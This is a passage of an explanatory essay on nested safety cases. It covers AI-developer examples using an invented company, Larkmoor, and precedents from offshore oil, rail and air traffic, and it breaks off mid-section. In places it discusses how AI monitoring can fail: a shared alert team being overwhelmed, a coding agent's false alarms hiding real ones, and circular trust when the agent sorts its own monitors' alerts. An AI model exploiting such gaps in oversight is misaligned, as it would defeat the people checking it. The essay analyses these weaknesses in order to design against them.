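# Nested safety and assurance cases for organisations and their systems

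## What a safety case is and how one can contain another

A safety case is an organised argument, with the evidence behind it, for believing that a particular system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, usually so that a regulator or board can read them before a major decision, such as whether to switch the system on. Since 2024, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started writing them too. A safety case usually covers one system, but most organisations run several with the same staff and managers, and someone may reasonably want an argument that the whole organisation is safe enough. The organisation's case can then contain a case for an individual system, and the two have to show different things.

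Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push a company to think through the dangers of its own plant. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. Most practitioners think they are effective, but some critics hold that they create false confidence.

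### Two definitions

Many writers on AI start from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system "for a given application in a given environment". The wording quoted here is from ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a chapter of the ministry's online safety manual. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted the definition for AI in 2024, and Anthropic, a frontier developer, adopted it from AISI.

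In the ministry's guidance, "safe" means that the remaining risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. ASEMS also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The case is all of the argument and evidence, which may be spread across many files. The report summarises the case at one point in the project and is usually the only part an outsider sees.

An assurance case is a broader term for an argument with the same structure as a safety case, but about any property, such as security or reliability. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the term. The standard comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for safety engineers. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing arguments as boxes and arrows, developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the standard's definition of an assurance case, the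 thing that must "operate as intended" can be "a system, service or organisation". The ministry's definition of a safety case covers only a system, as does the club's own explanation of safety cases. An organisation-level safety case therefore takes its subject, an organisation, from the definition of an assurance case and its property, safety, from the definition of a safety case.

### A small case in words

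A bakery owner wants to show that her large dough mixer is safe enough. Her *claim*, a statement that can be true or false and needs support, is that trained staff can use the mixer in this bakery without serious risk of injury. Her *argument* is that the mixer can badly hurt someone in two ways, by catching a hand in the turning arm or by electric shock, and that neither is still a serious danger. Lifting the hinged guard over the bowl stops the arm before a hand can reach it, and a breaker cuts the current if the wiring fails. Her *evidence* is an electrician's certificate and a log of 200 tests in which a technician lifted the guard and timed how long the arm took to stop. The *context* is this room, these trained adults, and no more dough than the manufacturer allows, so she would need a new case if she moved the mixer to a school kitchen.

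People tend to skip the argument that links the evidence to the claim. The log records that an arm stopped 200 times, but concluding that the mixer is safe also requires the claim that the arm and the current are the only serious dangers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds this fault in a published sketch of an AI safety case, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. GSN allows a claim to rest directly on evidence, so the criticism is strongest when the claim is as broad as that one.

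A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. Suppose the bakery staff tape down the switch under the guard on busy mornings. Then lifting the guard does not stop the arm, and one of the owner's claims is false. Or suppose an inspector points out that flour dust can explode. The owner's claims about the arm and the current are still true, but they are no longer enough to show that the mixer is safe. SCSC recommends that people argue against a case while they write and review it, to find such problems. AISI adds that finding none is weak evidence unless there is some reason to trust the search. A red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards, must be capable and have good reason to want to succeed.

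The taped switch has more to do with how the bakery runs its mornings than with the mixer. Defeaters like this are why a case for a system often ends up including claims about the organisation.

### One developer, three systems

Larkmoor is an invented frontier developer. It offers three AI systems: a chat assistant for the public, a coding agent for software companies and a research assistant for laboratories. One monitoring team reads the alerts from all three, and one board decides what Larkmoor releases. Real developers are organised somewhat like this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across most of the company's internal and external deployments of frontier models, and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

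Larkmoor's organisation-level case has this top claim:

> Everything Larkmoor does with its AI systems in 2027, taken together, has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

The figure comes from Buhl and colleagues, who use it to illustrate what a case for one AI system might promise. It is doubtful that any developer could demonstrate so small a risk today, but a number makes the logic easier to follow. The system-level case for the coding agent has a similar top claim:

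> The coding agent, as Larkmoor sells it to software companies in 2027 with its present safeguards and monitoring, has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

Nesting means using the coding agent's top claim as support for the company's. If the coding agent alone exceeded the figure, Larkmoor as a whole would exceed it, whatever the other two systems did. So the company's case needs the coding agent's claim and the matching claims for the chat assistant and the research assistant. Each claim applies only in its own context. If the sales team starts selling the coding agent to power stations, for example, the company's case loses that support until someone revises it. Engineers write such conditions down in a contract between the two cases.

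The defence ministry nests safety cases for equipment in a similar way. Where a ship carries a radar with its own safety case, ASEMS says the two cases should agree, including in their assumptions, and whoever is responsible for the ship must be satisfied that the radar is safe enough. Nesting a system's case in an organisation's case goes a step further. The coding agent's case also depends on Larkmoor, because it relies on "present monitoring" and the monitoring team belongs to the company. The minimum evidence ASEMS lists for any system includes evidence that the safety management system (the standing arrangements for finding, controlling and reviewing risks) operates as defined and that staff in key roles are competent.

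The argument becomes circular if Larkmoor is safe because its coding agent is safe, and the coding agent is safe because Larkmoor is well run. SCSC does not allow a claim to support itself, even indirectly. Larkmoor can avoid this by making a separate claim about the monitoring team, with its own evidence. It can place that claim beneath all three system-level cases, because GSN allows one claim to support several others.

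Feakins and colleagues are wary of dividing a safety case into parts at all. They criticise a proposal by Hilton and co-authors that includes a separate "pretraining safety case" for the first stage of a model's training. They argue that the stages of development depend on each other, so judging each one separately loses sight of the whole. The same concern applies to Larkmoor, whose three systems may well derive from one trained model. It is a reason not to build an organisation-level case only from system-level cases. A company of any size has to divide its case somewhere, but it can meet the objection by also making claims about whatever the division leaves out.

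### What three good cases leave out

Suppose that all three of Larkmoor's system-level cases are sound. The organisation-level claim still does not follow.

Larkmoor's engineers use an unreleased model every day to write software and run experiments, and they are training another. None of the three cases covers this work, which belongs to no product. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a safety case specific to internal use, focused on the extra risk that comes from greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters than the public gets. Other risks arise when products are used together. A customer may have the chat assistant write instructions that the coding agent then carries out, but Larkmoor tested each of them alone. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), evaluations of individual systems can miss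 harms that emerge only when a system interacts with society, and assessors should also study how several AI systems and people interact.

Risks also add up. If each of the three systems has a risk just under 1 in 10 million, their combined risk can be close to 3 in 10 million, and the company's claim is then false even though every case beneath it is true. Anthropic holds that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. One advantage is that a board can see it has to add the bounds, which it could miss if each case concluded only that its system was "safe".

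Adding the three cases' risks together may even understate the total, because the cases share a monitoring team. Suppose the team can read 500 alerts a day, and each case expects at most 300 from its own system. Each author correctly concluded that the team can handle 300. But if all three systems produce 300 alerts on the same day, the team can't read all 900, and the safeguard fails in all three cases at once. The team's capacity is a shared assumption, meaning a claim on which several system-level cases depend, and nobody who reads one case at a time will notice the problem. ASEMS raises a related concern about a single system, where several temporary limits on its use might each be sensible but interact in a way that degrades safety.

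At Larkmoor, the same few people wrote all three cases, under the same managers and launch dates. If they do not know how to draw out what a model can do, or if one of them leaves out a bad result, all three cases may err in the same direction, and a reader may find no sign of it in the text. A statement that the work was done carefully would not settle the matter, because the same people would have written it. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when a case has become a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in the autumn of 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes him as saying that the companies are not nearly careful enough and that the remedy must include culture as well as rules and laws. This is one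 man's account and does not show that any particular report was wrong, but it gives readers reason to ask about the conditions in which people wrote such reports.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for advanced systems. Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and co-authors as implying that arguments from a developer's organisation and training culture suit only systems of low capability. They suggest instead that the more capable a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it. Their position seems stronger, because most of the evidence about a very capable model comes from tests that its developer designs, runs and reports. It is harder to say what the organisation-level case should claim. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a component that can be installed, because the elements of a culture do not reduce risk by a predictable amount.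 Larkmoor would do better to make claims that somebody can check, such as who can stop a launch and what happened to the last ten concerns that staff raised.

The bakery's owner could learn about the taped switch from an inspector or from one of her bakers, and Larkmoor's board can likewise learn about problems from outside assessors or from staff. An outside assessor is a person or body outside the organisation that checks a claim, its evidence or compliance with a policy. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that four research groups agreed to do this at OpenAI in November 2026. An internal reporting channel lets staff raise a safety concern inside the organisation but outside their line of management. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post about whistleblowing policies, rests partly on the expectation that insiders will flag most risks through such channels first.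 Both sources give the board information besides the word of the people who wrote the case, though they don't ensure that those people are honest.

### A policy is not a case

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks across all its models. It sets out what people will do but doesn't argue that doing it is enough, as a safety case would. A developer with a framework may therefore still lack a safety case at the organisation level, even though it may think it has that level covered.

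Larkmoor's policy might promise that the monitoring team will read every serious alert within one hour. The team could keep that promise and still fail to prevent harm if the coding agent can do irreversible damage in ten minutes. A case would therefore need to claim both that the team reads the alerts within an hour and that an hour is soon enough. The logs are enough to verify the first claim. The second requires tests of how fast the agent can do harm and an argument that those tests resemble real use.

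Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction. They define a safety case as ultimately concerning an outcome, so showing that the design meets a standard or that the developer used the best available tests is not enough. A developer can build a case on its framework, for instance by arguing that a model stays below the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer must also justify the thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough to release in the chosen way.

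*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes the usual division of labour, in which the framework applies across the organisation and each safety case tests one system against it. Neither is an organisation-level argument that the framework is enough for all the systems together. Older industries have a similar gap in security. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, found that companies mostly assembled security evidence team by team, without an overarching organisational framework, and that the obstacles were primarily organisational rather than technical.

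The AI policies also contain little about the people who must carry them out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), 8 of 12 providers score 10% or lower on risk culture. The score reflects what a company has put in its framework, and its practice may be better. For an organisation-level case, Larkmoor would need to argue that one hour is soon enough for all three systems on a day with 900 alerts, and also for the unreleased model that its own engineers use.

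## Two levels of safety case in offshore oil, railways and air traffic, 1988 to 2015

Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a fire killed 167 men on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, on 6 July 1988. In *Inferno at sea*, Midttun (2018) traces the disaster to routine maintenance. Workers had shut down one of two pumps. When the other pump stopped, a control room operator restarted the first without knowing that work on it was unfinished. Gas leaked and exploded, and a series of fires destroyed the platform.

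Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* quotes him as saying that he had expected an inquiry about hardware but soon found that every issue involved the management of safety. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told the House of Commons that the inquiry had found Occidental's senior managers too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and people on board too little trained for a major emergency (Hansard, 1990). It also found that more people in the accommodation block might have survived if somebody had told them to get out any way they could.

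Occidental's permit-to-work system was meant to tell each shift what maintenance was under way, and should have prevented the mistake with the pump. Wakeham said the system had broken down in an earlier accident, for which Occidental had paid a fine. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said the company had not changed its arrangements afterwards.

Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). Dobson told the Commons that the Department of Energy had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Cullen doubted that this type of inspection could assess how well an operator managed safety, even with more inspectors. Testing a valve, for example, may not reveal why the night shift didn't know that a pump had been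 taken apart.

Cullen therefore wanted each operator to make the argument itself. The operator would write a safety case for every installation, covering the company's safety management system, the controls on major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The operator would also have to audit its management system regularly, and the regulator would review those audits. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) quotes Cullen's view that the case is primarily for the company, to assure itself that its operations are safe, and only secondarily for the regulator.

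Writing one case per installation makes sense because a platform with 200 people aboard and a small one that usually stands empty have different hazards and need different means of escape. But the management system may be much the same across a company's fleet. Cullen put the claim about the organisation inside the case for each system. Larkmoor, the invented AI developer, mainly did the reverse, using the coding agent's case to support the company's.

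### The offshore rules of 2015

Parliament received Cullen's report in 1990, and the first safety case regulations followed in 1992. From the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted case. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains that the 2015 regulations replaced those of 2005 and are based on EU directive 2013/30/EU. The EU adopted that directive after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. The 2015 regulations added protection of the sea and coast to the existing protection of workers.

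*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, as they stood in July 2015, place most duties on the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile rig. The regulator, or "competent authority", is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) acting jointly with a government minister.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who accepts it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
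| Corporate major accident prevention policy | Operator or owner | No separate acceptance | The company monitors whether it works |
| Safety and environmental management system | Operator or owner | The regulator judges it through the safety case | An auditor, who may be an employee |
| Installation safety case | Operator or owner | The regulator | The company, at least every five years, and the regulator |
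| Verification scheme for critical equipment | Operator or owner, with the verifier | No separate acceptance | An independent verifier |
| Confidential reporting of concerns | The regulator sets it up | Not applicable | The regulator investigates |

The corporate policy applies to all the company's installations in British waters and outside the EU. It sets out the company's aims for controlling major accidents and how its directors will achieve those aims. Schedule 1 of the 2015 regulations also requires measures to build and maintain a strong safety culture. The management system supplies the people, procedures and resources to carry out the policy.

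The safety case must show that this management system is adequate to keep the company within the law and to manage its contractors. It must also show that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and chosen suitable controls. An operator sends the case to the regulator at least six months before a production platform starts work, and an owner sends one at least three months before moving a mobile rig into place. Any material change needs a new acceptance from the regulator. The regulator can also direct the company to revise a case. If the revisions are not good enough, the regulator can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. Failing to follow the safety procedures described in a current case is a criminal offence.

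An independent verifier examines the equipment, including computer programs, whose failure could cause a major accident or that is meant to prevent or limit one. Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for. They report to the company, which must record any reservations and take them into account before it submits its safety case.

Audits of the management system are less independent, because the auditor may work for the company if they are separate enough from the system to judge it objectively. The 2015 rules therefore guarantee an outside check on the fire pumps but leave the outside check on management to the regulator. This may seem surprising after Piper Alpha, but equipment is easier to verify, because a verifier can run a pump and measure the flow. No comparable test shows whether managers are too easily satisfied.

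Staff can report some of the problems that an auditor misses. The regulator must provide a confidential way to report safety concerns and investigate them without naming the person who raised them. The company must tell its employees and contractors about it, including in training. According to the Health and Safety Executive (2022), regulators assessed 57 offshore safety cases and followed up 23 workplace health and safety concerns in 2021.

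The regulations also cover work on one installation that could materially change the risk on another, such as a mobile rig drilling beside a production platform. The companies must notify the regulator at least 21 days before the work starts, and may not start if the regulator objects. A sound safety case for each installation is not enough here, for the same reason that Larkmoor could not rely on separate tests of its chat assistant and its coding agent.

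Under the offshore rules, there is no accepted argument that the company as a whole is safe enough. The corporate policy covers the whole company, but it is a statement of aims and arrangements, much like an AI developer's safety framework. The regulator comes closest to judging the organisation when it decides that an operator no longer has the capacity to meet its legal duties. The regulator must then tell the authority that licenses the operator's work.

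### Railways: company cases and signalling cases

On the railways, safety cases covered whole operators. When the government broke up British Rail in the 1990s, the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 required Railtrack, the company that ran the track, to have a safety case accepted by HSE. Train operators also needed safety cases, but they submitted theirs to Railtrack, which judged them and earned much of its income from the same operators.

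In October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit another train, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Cullen also chaired the inquiry into this accident. Under the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000, train operators sent their cases directly to HSE, which removed the commercial conflict.

The operators' safety cases lasted only until 2006, when Britain implemented a 2004 EU directive through the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006. The directive had introduced a common form of railway safety certificate, partly so that operators could work across borders without satisfying a different national scheme in each country. Under the regulations, a train operator needed a safety certificate and a company running track needed a safety authorisation, both granted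 on the basis of the company's safety management system. The change was limited in practice, because an operator's case had already consisted largely of a description of its management system and its risk assessments, and the duty to assess and control risks remained. But the regulator now checked a management system against set criteria instead of assessing a case the operator had made for its own operation. This made certificates easier to compare between companies and countries, but left less room for an argument about the dangers particular to one railway.

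Signalling engineers kept their safety cases, which the European standard EN 50129 divides into three kinds. For a level crossing, a *generic product* case might cover a sensor that counts passing wheels, whatever railway buys it. A *generic application* case covers a standard crossing design that uses the sensor. A *specific application* case covers the crossing on one road, with its own wiring and settings. If the sensor's case holds only for trains below a certain speed, the crossing's designers must either show that trains stay below that speed or pass the condition on to whoever installs the crossing.

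Under EN 50129, the safety case for one system can sit within the case for a larger one, but each case also contains claims about organisations, because it must include evidence of how the people responsible managed quality and safety during the work. A buyer can therefore rely on a sensor's safety case without auditing the factory from scratch, provided that somebody independent has assessed the case.

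Even with all of this, a company might not know that its drivers were worried about a signal. Cullen said in a 2018 speech that warning signs frequently come before major accidents, and Energy Voice quotes him as saying that people had treated some of them as commonplace. The Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS) gave railway staff another way to report such signs. It began in 1996 as a scheme for ScotRail staff, run from the University of Strathclyde, and became national after Ladbroke Grove. A driver could report a concern to CIRAS instead of to a manager. CIRAS removed the details that could identify the driver, sent the concern to the company responsible and passed back the reply.

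CIRAS helped on a railway divided among companies, where a driver's employer might not own the signal that worried the driver. It also produced evidence that the people writing a safety case had not selected. But CIRAS was not a regulator and could not make a company act. Offshore reports go directly to a body that can stop an installation from operating. That is a reason to prefer the offshore route for urgent dangers, although some staff may be more willing to use a service that cannot punish their employer.

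### Air traffic: the service and the change

Air traffic control uses two kinds of safety case that are closer to the nesting described for Larkmoor. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, distinguishes a *unit safety case*, for an ongoing service, from a *project safety case*, for a substantial change to that service. The unit case covers the airspace, equipment, people and procedures of a unit, such as one control centre. It combines a prediction that the service will be safe with audits and monitoring to show that it has been. It must also show that the unit has a process for managing future changes.

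EUROCONTROL gives free route airspace as an example of a change that needs a project case. In this airspace, airlines plan their own paths between entry and exit points instead of following fixed airways. The steps below follow EUROCONTROL's manual, with invented details for one control centre.

1. The project team drafts an initial safety argument and a plan for the evidence it will need.
2. The team looks for hazards and sets a limit on how often each may occur. One is that a controller overlooks two aircraft converging at an unfamiliar point, since under the old airways everyone knew where paths crossed.
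3. The team turns those limits into requirements, such as a conflict-warning tool and simulator training for every controller.
4. Before the switch, the team gathers evidence that the tool and the training meet the requirements. It also assesses the risk of the switch itself, since the first night of a new system has dangers of its own.
5. The regulator approves the project case, the centre opens the free routes, and the unit case absorbs the project case.
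6. The centre monitors the traffic and updates the unit case if aircraft come too close more often than predicted.

The project team normally considers only the risks that the change creates or alters. It assumes, or takes from the unit case, that the service was at least tolerably safe beforehand, so it does not have to prove that the whole centre is safe. This saves a lot of work, but it means that every project at the centre relies on the same assumption about the starting level of safety. If ten projects in a row each raise the risk by 5 percent, which each team could reasonably call small, together they raise it by 63 percent. Only somebody who looks at the unit as a whole will see the total, which may be why EUROCONTROL warns that a unit case is more than a collection of project cases.

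### Did accidents fall?

*An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (Health and Safety Executive, 1995) was an early attempt to measure what offshore safety cases had achieved. It used 13 cases that gave figures for risk before and after planned improvements. The companies' own calculations implied about 4 deaths a year across the 13 installations before the improvements and 1.19 after, a fall of about 70 percent. On one platform dating from 1978, a worker's yearly chance of being killed fell from 3.9 in 1,000 to 0.83 in 1,000. On a small, normally unmanned installation it stayed at 5.2 in 1,000, the highest of the 13 after the improvements.

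These were predictions by the companies that had to justify their installations, and they assumed that planned work would be finished. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the fall. All three were being substantially modified, partly for commercial reasons, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

Later counts of actual deaths are low. Oil & Gas Advancement reports eight in the ten years to 2014/15, and HSE reports four in the ten years to 2021. These totals don't include helicopter crashes, one of which killed 16 people off Scotland in April 2009. About 33,700 people worked offshore in 2014/15. If the workforce was about that size throughout the preceding decade, the rate was between 2 and 3 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. The 13 safety cases had predicted about 53 per 100,000 even after the improvements. This gap does not prove the predictions wrong, because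 they included transport accidents and rare disasters, and a decade without a disaster is weak evidence of how likely one is.

*Offshore Safety Management Systems* makes a related point about the older figures, which a few major disasters had raised. Suppose that before the reforms Britain could expect a fire like Piper Alpha once every 30 years. Even if the reforms had achieved nothing, there would be about a 40 percent chance of no such fire in the 27 years from 1988 to 2015. The absence of a second Piper Alpha is therefore, on its own, only weak evidence that safety cases work.

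Oil and gas leaks are a better measure because they are more frequent and can lead to the same kind of disaster. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts them because Cullen recommended it, according to its *Hydrocarbon releases system*, so comparison with the years before the fire is difficult. WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* reports that the more serious leaks fell from 139 to 113 over two years, during a campaign aimed specifically at leaks. Minor leaks had risen sharply, but HSE suspected that this was due to better reporting. There were still 91 releases in 2021, and *HSE report 2023* (2024), from the industry trade body Offshore Energies UK, calls the level "unacceptably high".

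More general figures improved too. Offshore Engineer's *UK* puts reportable incidents in 2017 at 255, or 67 percent below 2000-01. It is hard to say how much of this came from safety cases. By the end of 1990, before the regulations existed, operators were expected to have spent £750 million on safety since the fire, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. Some of that spending may have anticipated the new rules. When researchers asked 21 companies in the mid-1990s what had shaped their safety management systems, nine said the regulations had influenced them directly and ten named Cullen's report as the main influence. The regulations had come out of that report, so the companies could hardly separate the two influences.

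The railways present the same difficulty. By the end of 2003 the industry had fitted a system that automatically brakes many trains after they pass a red signal, so safety cases can't be the only cause of any later fall in collisions. EUROCONTROL said it chose safety cases for its own programmes because experience had shown them to be effective, but it was already committed to them when it said so.

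The better evidence comes from changes that followed a regulator's question about a particular case. The Health and Safety Executive lists several from its first round of assessments. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another promised more heat protection on the route to the lifeboats. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that the risks to the crew were tolerable, withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. There is less evidence that the companies themselves changed. In a sample of HSE's formal concerns about companies' cases, almost 45 percent were about engineering and only 15 percent were about management systems, although Cullen had found the underlying causes of Piper Alpha in communication and management.

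## How system cases are joined to a larger case, 2001 onwards

In air traffic control, the case for a control centre incorporates the case for each approved change, and under EN 50129 a level crossing's case can rely on a case for its sensors. Someone has to check that the arguments in the two cases fit together, often after different people have written them. In 2001, Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, set out a method for this check while working on an aircraft problem.

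Aircraft designers wanted to replace many separate computers with a few shared ones that each ran several programs, such as navigation and fuel management. An operator could then add or move a program without rebuilding the electronics. But a traditional safety case covers one fixed arrangement of parts, so engineers would often have had to reassess the whole case after each change. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the case along the same lines as the system, so that engineers who replaced a program could replace its part of the argument and keep the rest. Larkmoor would have a similar problem if it changed the model behind each of its three products several times a year.

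### Modules and contracts

Kelly's method divides a safety case into modules, each with its own top claim and a stated boundary. Other parts of the case may rely on a module. At Larkmoor, the coding agent's case can be one module and the argument about the monitoring team another.

A module's author marks some of its claims as public, which means other authors may use them. To use one, an author copies it word for word into their own argument and adds the name of the module that contains its support. In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and such a copy an "away goal". The support normally stays in the original module, where anyone who doubts the claim can find it.

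Each module also has an interface that lists its public claims, its evidence and context, any claims that still lack support, and everything it takes from other modules. Kelly wants the interface to show all the context, including conditions deep inside the argument. He uses the Ariane 5 rocket to show the danger of reusing a part without knowing its conditions. Its makers had kept guidance software from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, and the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996.

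When two modules fit together, their authors record in a contract what one module must establish for the other and under what conditions. They can then change a module's argument or replace its evidence without affecting anyone who relies on the module, provided that it still meets the contract.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains GSN, developed this part of the notation further in the 2021 standard, which lets authors publish an interface and keep the argument behind it private, for example to protect a supplier's designs. Larkmoor might accept that from a supplier. It has less reason to keep the arguments in its own cases private from staff writing the others, who could then miss an unstated assumption that two cases share.

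### Joining the coding agent's case to the company's

Larkmoor's target for an event that kills 1,000 people was 1 in 10 million, which makes for awkward arithmetic. Suppose the board also sets a limit for a serious accident, which it defines as one that kills anybody or does more than £10 million of damage. The company's top claim is that everything it does with its AI systems in 2027, taken together, has less than a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. To support it, the company's case needs this claim, among others:

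> The coding agent has less than a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident in 2027.

The company's team first compares this claim with the public claim in the coding agent's module, which can be the same or stronger, such as less than 1 in 10,000. Even if the numbers are the same, the claims may not match, because the two teams may define an accident differently. The coding agent's team might count only accidents that happen while the agent is running code, while the board also wants to count a hospital system that fails six months later because of a bug the agent wrote. The coding agent's team must then extend its argument to cover later accidents, or the company must find another module that covers them. Kelly allows several modules to support one claim together.

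The author then compares the contexts. In the GSN standard's example, one module relies on a claim being true seven days a week, but another supports it only from Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid even if the evidence for weekdays is good enough. Larkmoor's case has a similar gap, because the coding agent's team tested the January version of the model and the company plans to replace it in June. Either the promise ends in June, or the team must repeat every test that depends on the version.

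Kelly warns that this check, though easy to state, is hard to carry out because pieces of evidence contain assumptions. For example, one module's analysis may treat two parts as independent when a diagram in another shows they are connected. He advises authors not to make a context narrower than their argument requires. If one module applies only between 10 and 20°C and another only between 20 and 30°C, the two conflict, though a little more testing might have let both cover the whole range.

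The coding agent's case also includes the assumption that the monitoring team reads every serious alert within an hour. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. That may be acceptable while the case stands alone, but the company's case should support the assumption with a monitoring module whose claim covers all three products together. Since the team can read only 500 alerts a day, Larkmoor could either hire more people or limit each product to 160 alerts a day, pausing any product that reaches the limit.

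Kelly recommends that claims between modules describe the result and leave out how it is achieved. If the monitoring claim in the contract requires a person to read each alert within an hour but does not name the software they use, the team can change the software without invalidating the contract. He also recommends requiring only the minimum acceptable from another module, since a module that guarantees more will still meet that requirement.

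In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) apply similar checks between companies. A supplier's case guarantees something about a component, such as a sensor that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. The manufacturer uses that guarantee in its case for the whole machine, and the company that runs the machine makes a case for how it uses it. Some assumptions have no module to support them. An infrared camera can detect workers only if their body heat is visible, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. Similarly, the coding agent's case may assume that customers do not connect the agent to industrial machinery. Larkmoor can't guarantee this itself, so it has to make it a condition of sale and check whether customers comply.

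Finally, the author checks for circular support. Two modules may support each other as long as no claim ends up supporting itself. For example, the coding agent's case can rely on the monitoring team to read alerts quickly, while the monitoring team's case relies on the agent to keep complete logs. This is fine if the evidence for complete logs does not depend on monitoring.

The argument could become circular later if the team began using the coding agent to sort alerts by urgency. The team would be fast enough only if the agent sorted the alerts properly, and the company would trust the agent to do so only because the team was watching it. The author can find a circle like this by drawing an arrow from each claim to the claims that support it and following the arrows from one module to the next. If a path returns to its starting point, the argument is circular. Larkmoor could break this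 circle by testing the agent on alerts that people had already sorted.

After these checks, the contract might contain the following:

| Entry | Agreed content |
|---|---|
| Modules | Company case, coding agent case, monitoring case |
| Claim the company needs | The coding agent has less than a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident in 2027 |
| Claim the coding agent's case offers | The same, now including accidents from code the agent wrote |
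| Shared context | Sales to software companies; January version of the model, with new tests before the June version replaces it |
| Support from the monitoring case | A person reads every serious alert within an hour, for up to 160 alerts a day from the coding agent |
| Restriction on customers | No connection to industrial machinery |
| Evidence the authors compared | Test results for the agent, staffing records, response times |

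The working group adds a check that the matched claims are enough to support the claim above them. The contract may be enough to support the claim about the coding agent, but the company's top claim needs more support.

### Adding up the risk

Larkmoor's limit on the chance of a serious accident is 10 in 10,000 a year. Each of its three products has a case that its risk is below 2 in 10,000, so the three together add at most 6 in 10,000. That leaves 4 in 10,000 for everything that no system-level case covers.

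The chance of a serious accident with at least one product is never greater than the sum of the chances for each product, even if the accidents are not independent. If a single faulty update could cause a serious accident with all three products at once, the true chance would be lower than the sum, because the sum counts that event three times.

But the sum assumes that each of the three bounds is correct, and that all the cases use the same year and the same definition of a serious accident. Larkmoor must also show that the risk from its other activities stays within the remaining 4 in 10,000. These activities include internal use of unreleased models, training, and customers' use of two products together. Without an argument about them, nobody knows whether the company is within that limit. A fourth product with a risk of 2 in 10,000 would also use up half of the remainder.

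Kelly wanted further modules for the combined effects of the parts, because he did not expect arguments about the separate parts to make a complete case. In his simplest example, an aircraft runs two programs. Each program has its own module, a third module covers the interactions between the programs, and a top module relies on all three.

Some interactions are intentional, as when one program sends data to another. Kelly also takes the idea from the railway standard that an intentional connection can have unintended effects. A faulty processor might flood a shared connection with messages and disturb a healthy processor. Similarly, the coding agent could produce so many false alarms that Larkmoor's monitoring team misses a real one from the research assistant.

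Interactions are easier to argue about if the designers have limited them. Bate and Kelly (2003) hold that modular arguments require a system whose designers deliberately made its parts independent. On a shared aircraft computer, designers can keep one program from overwriting another's memory or taking its processor time. Larkmoor's engineers have no comparable way to confine a flaw in a common model to one product. Feakins and colleagues' objection to dividing a case into parts is therefore stronger for AI than for aircraft. Larkmoor can still use modules, but it should list the common model as a shared assumption and make a separate argument about it.

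### Adding up the doubt

The risk sum relies on the three cases being sound, meaning that their claims are true and support their conclusions. Suppose Larkmoor's reviewers are 98 percent confident in the part of each case that concerns only its own product, and 97 percent confident in the monitoring claim, on which all three cases depend.

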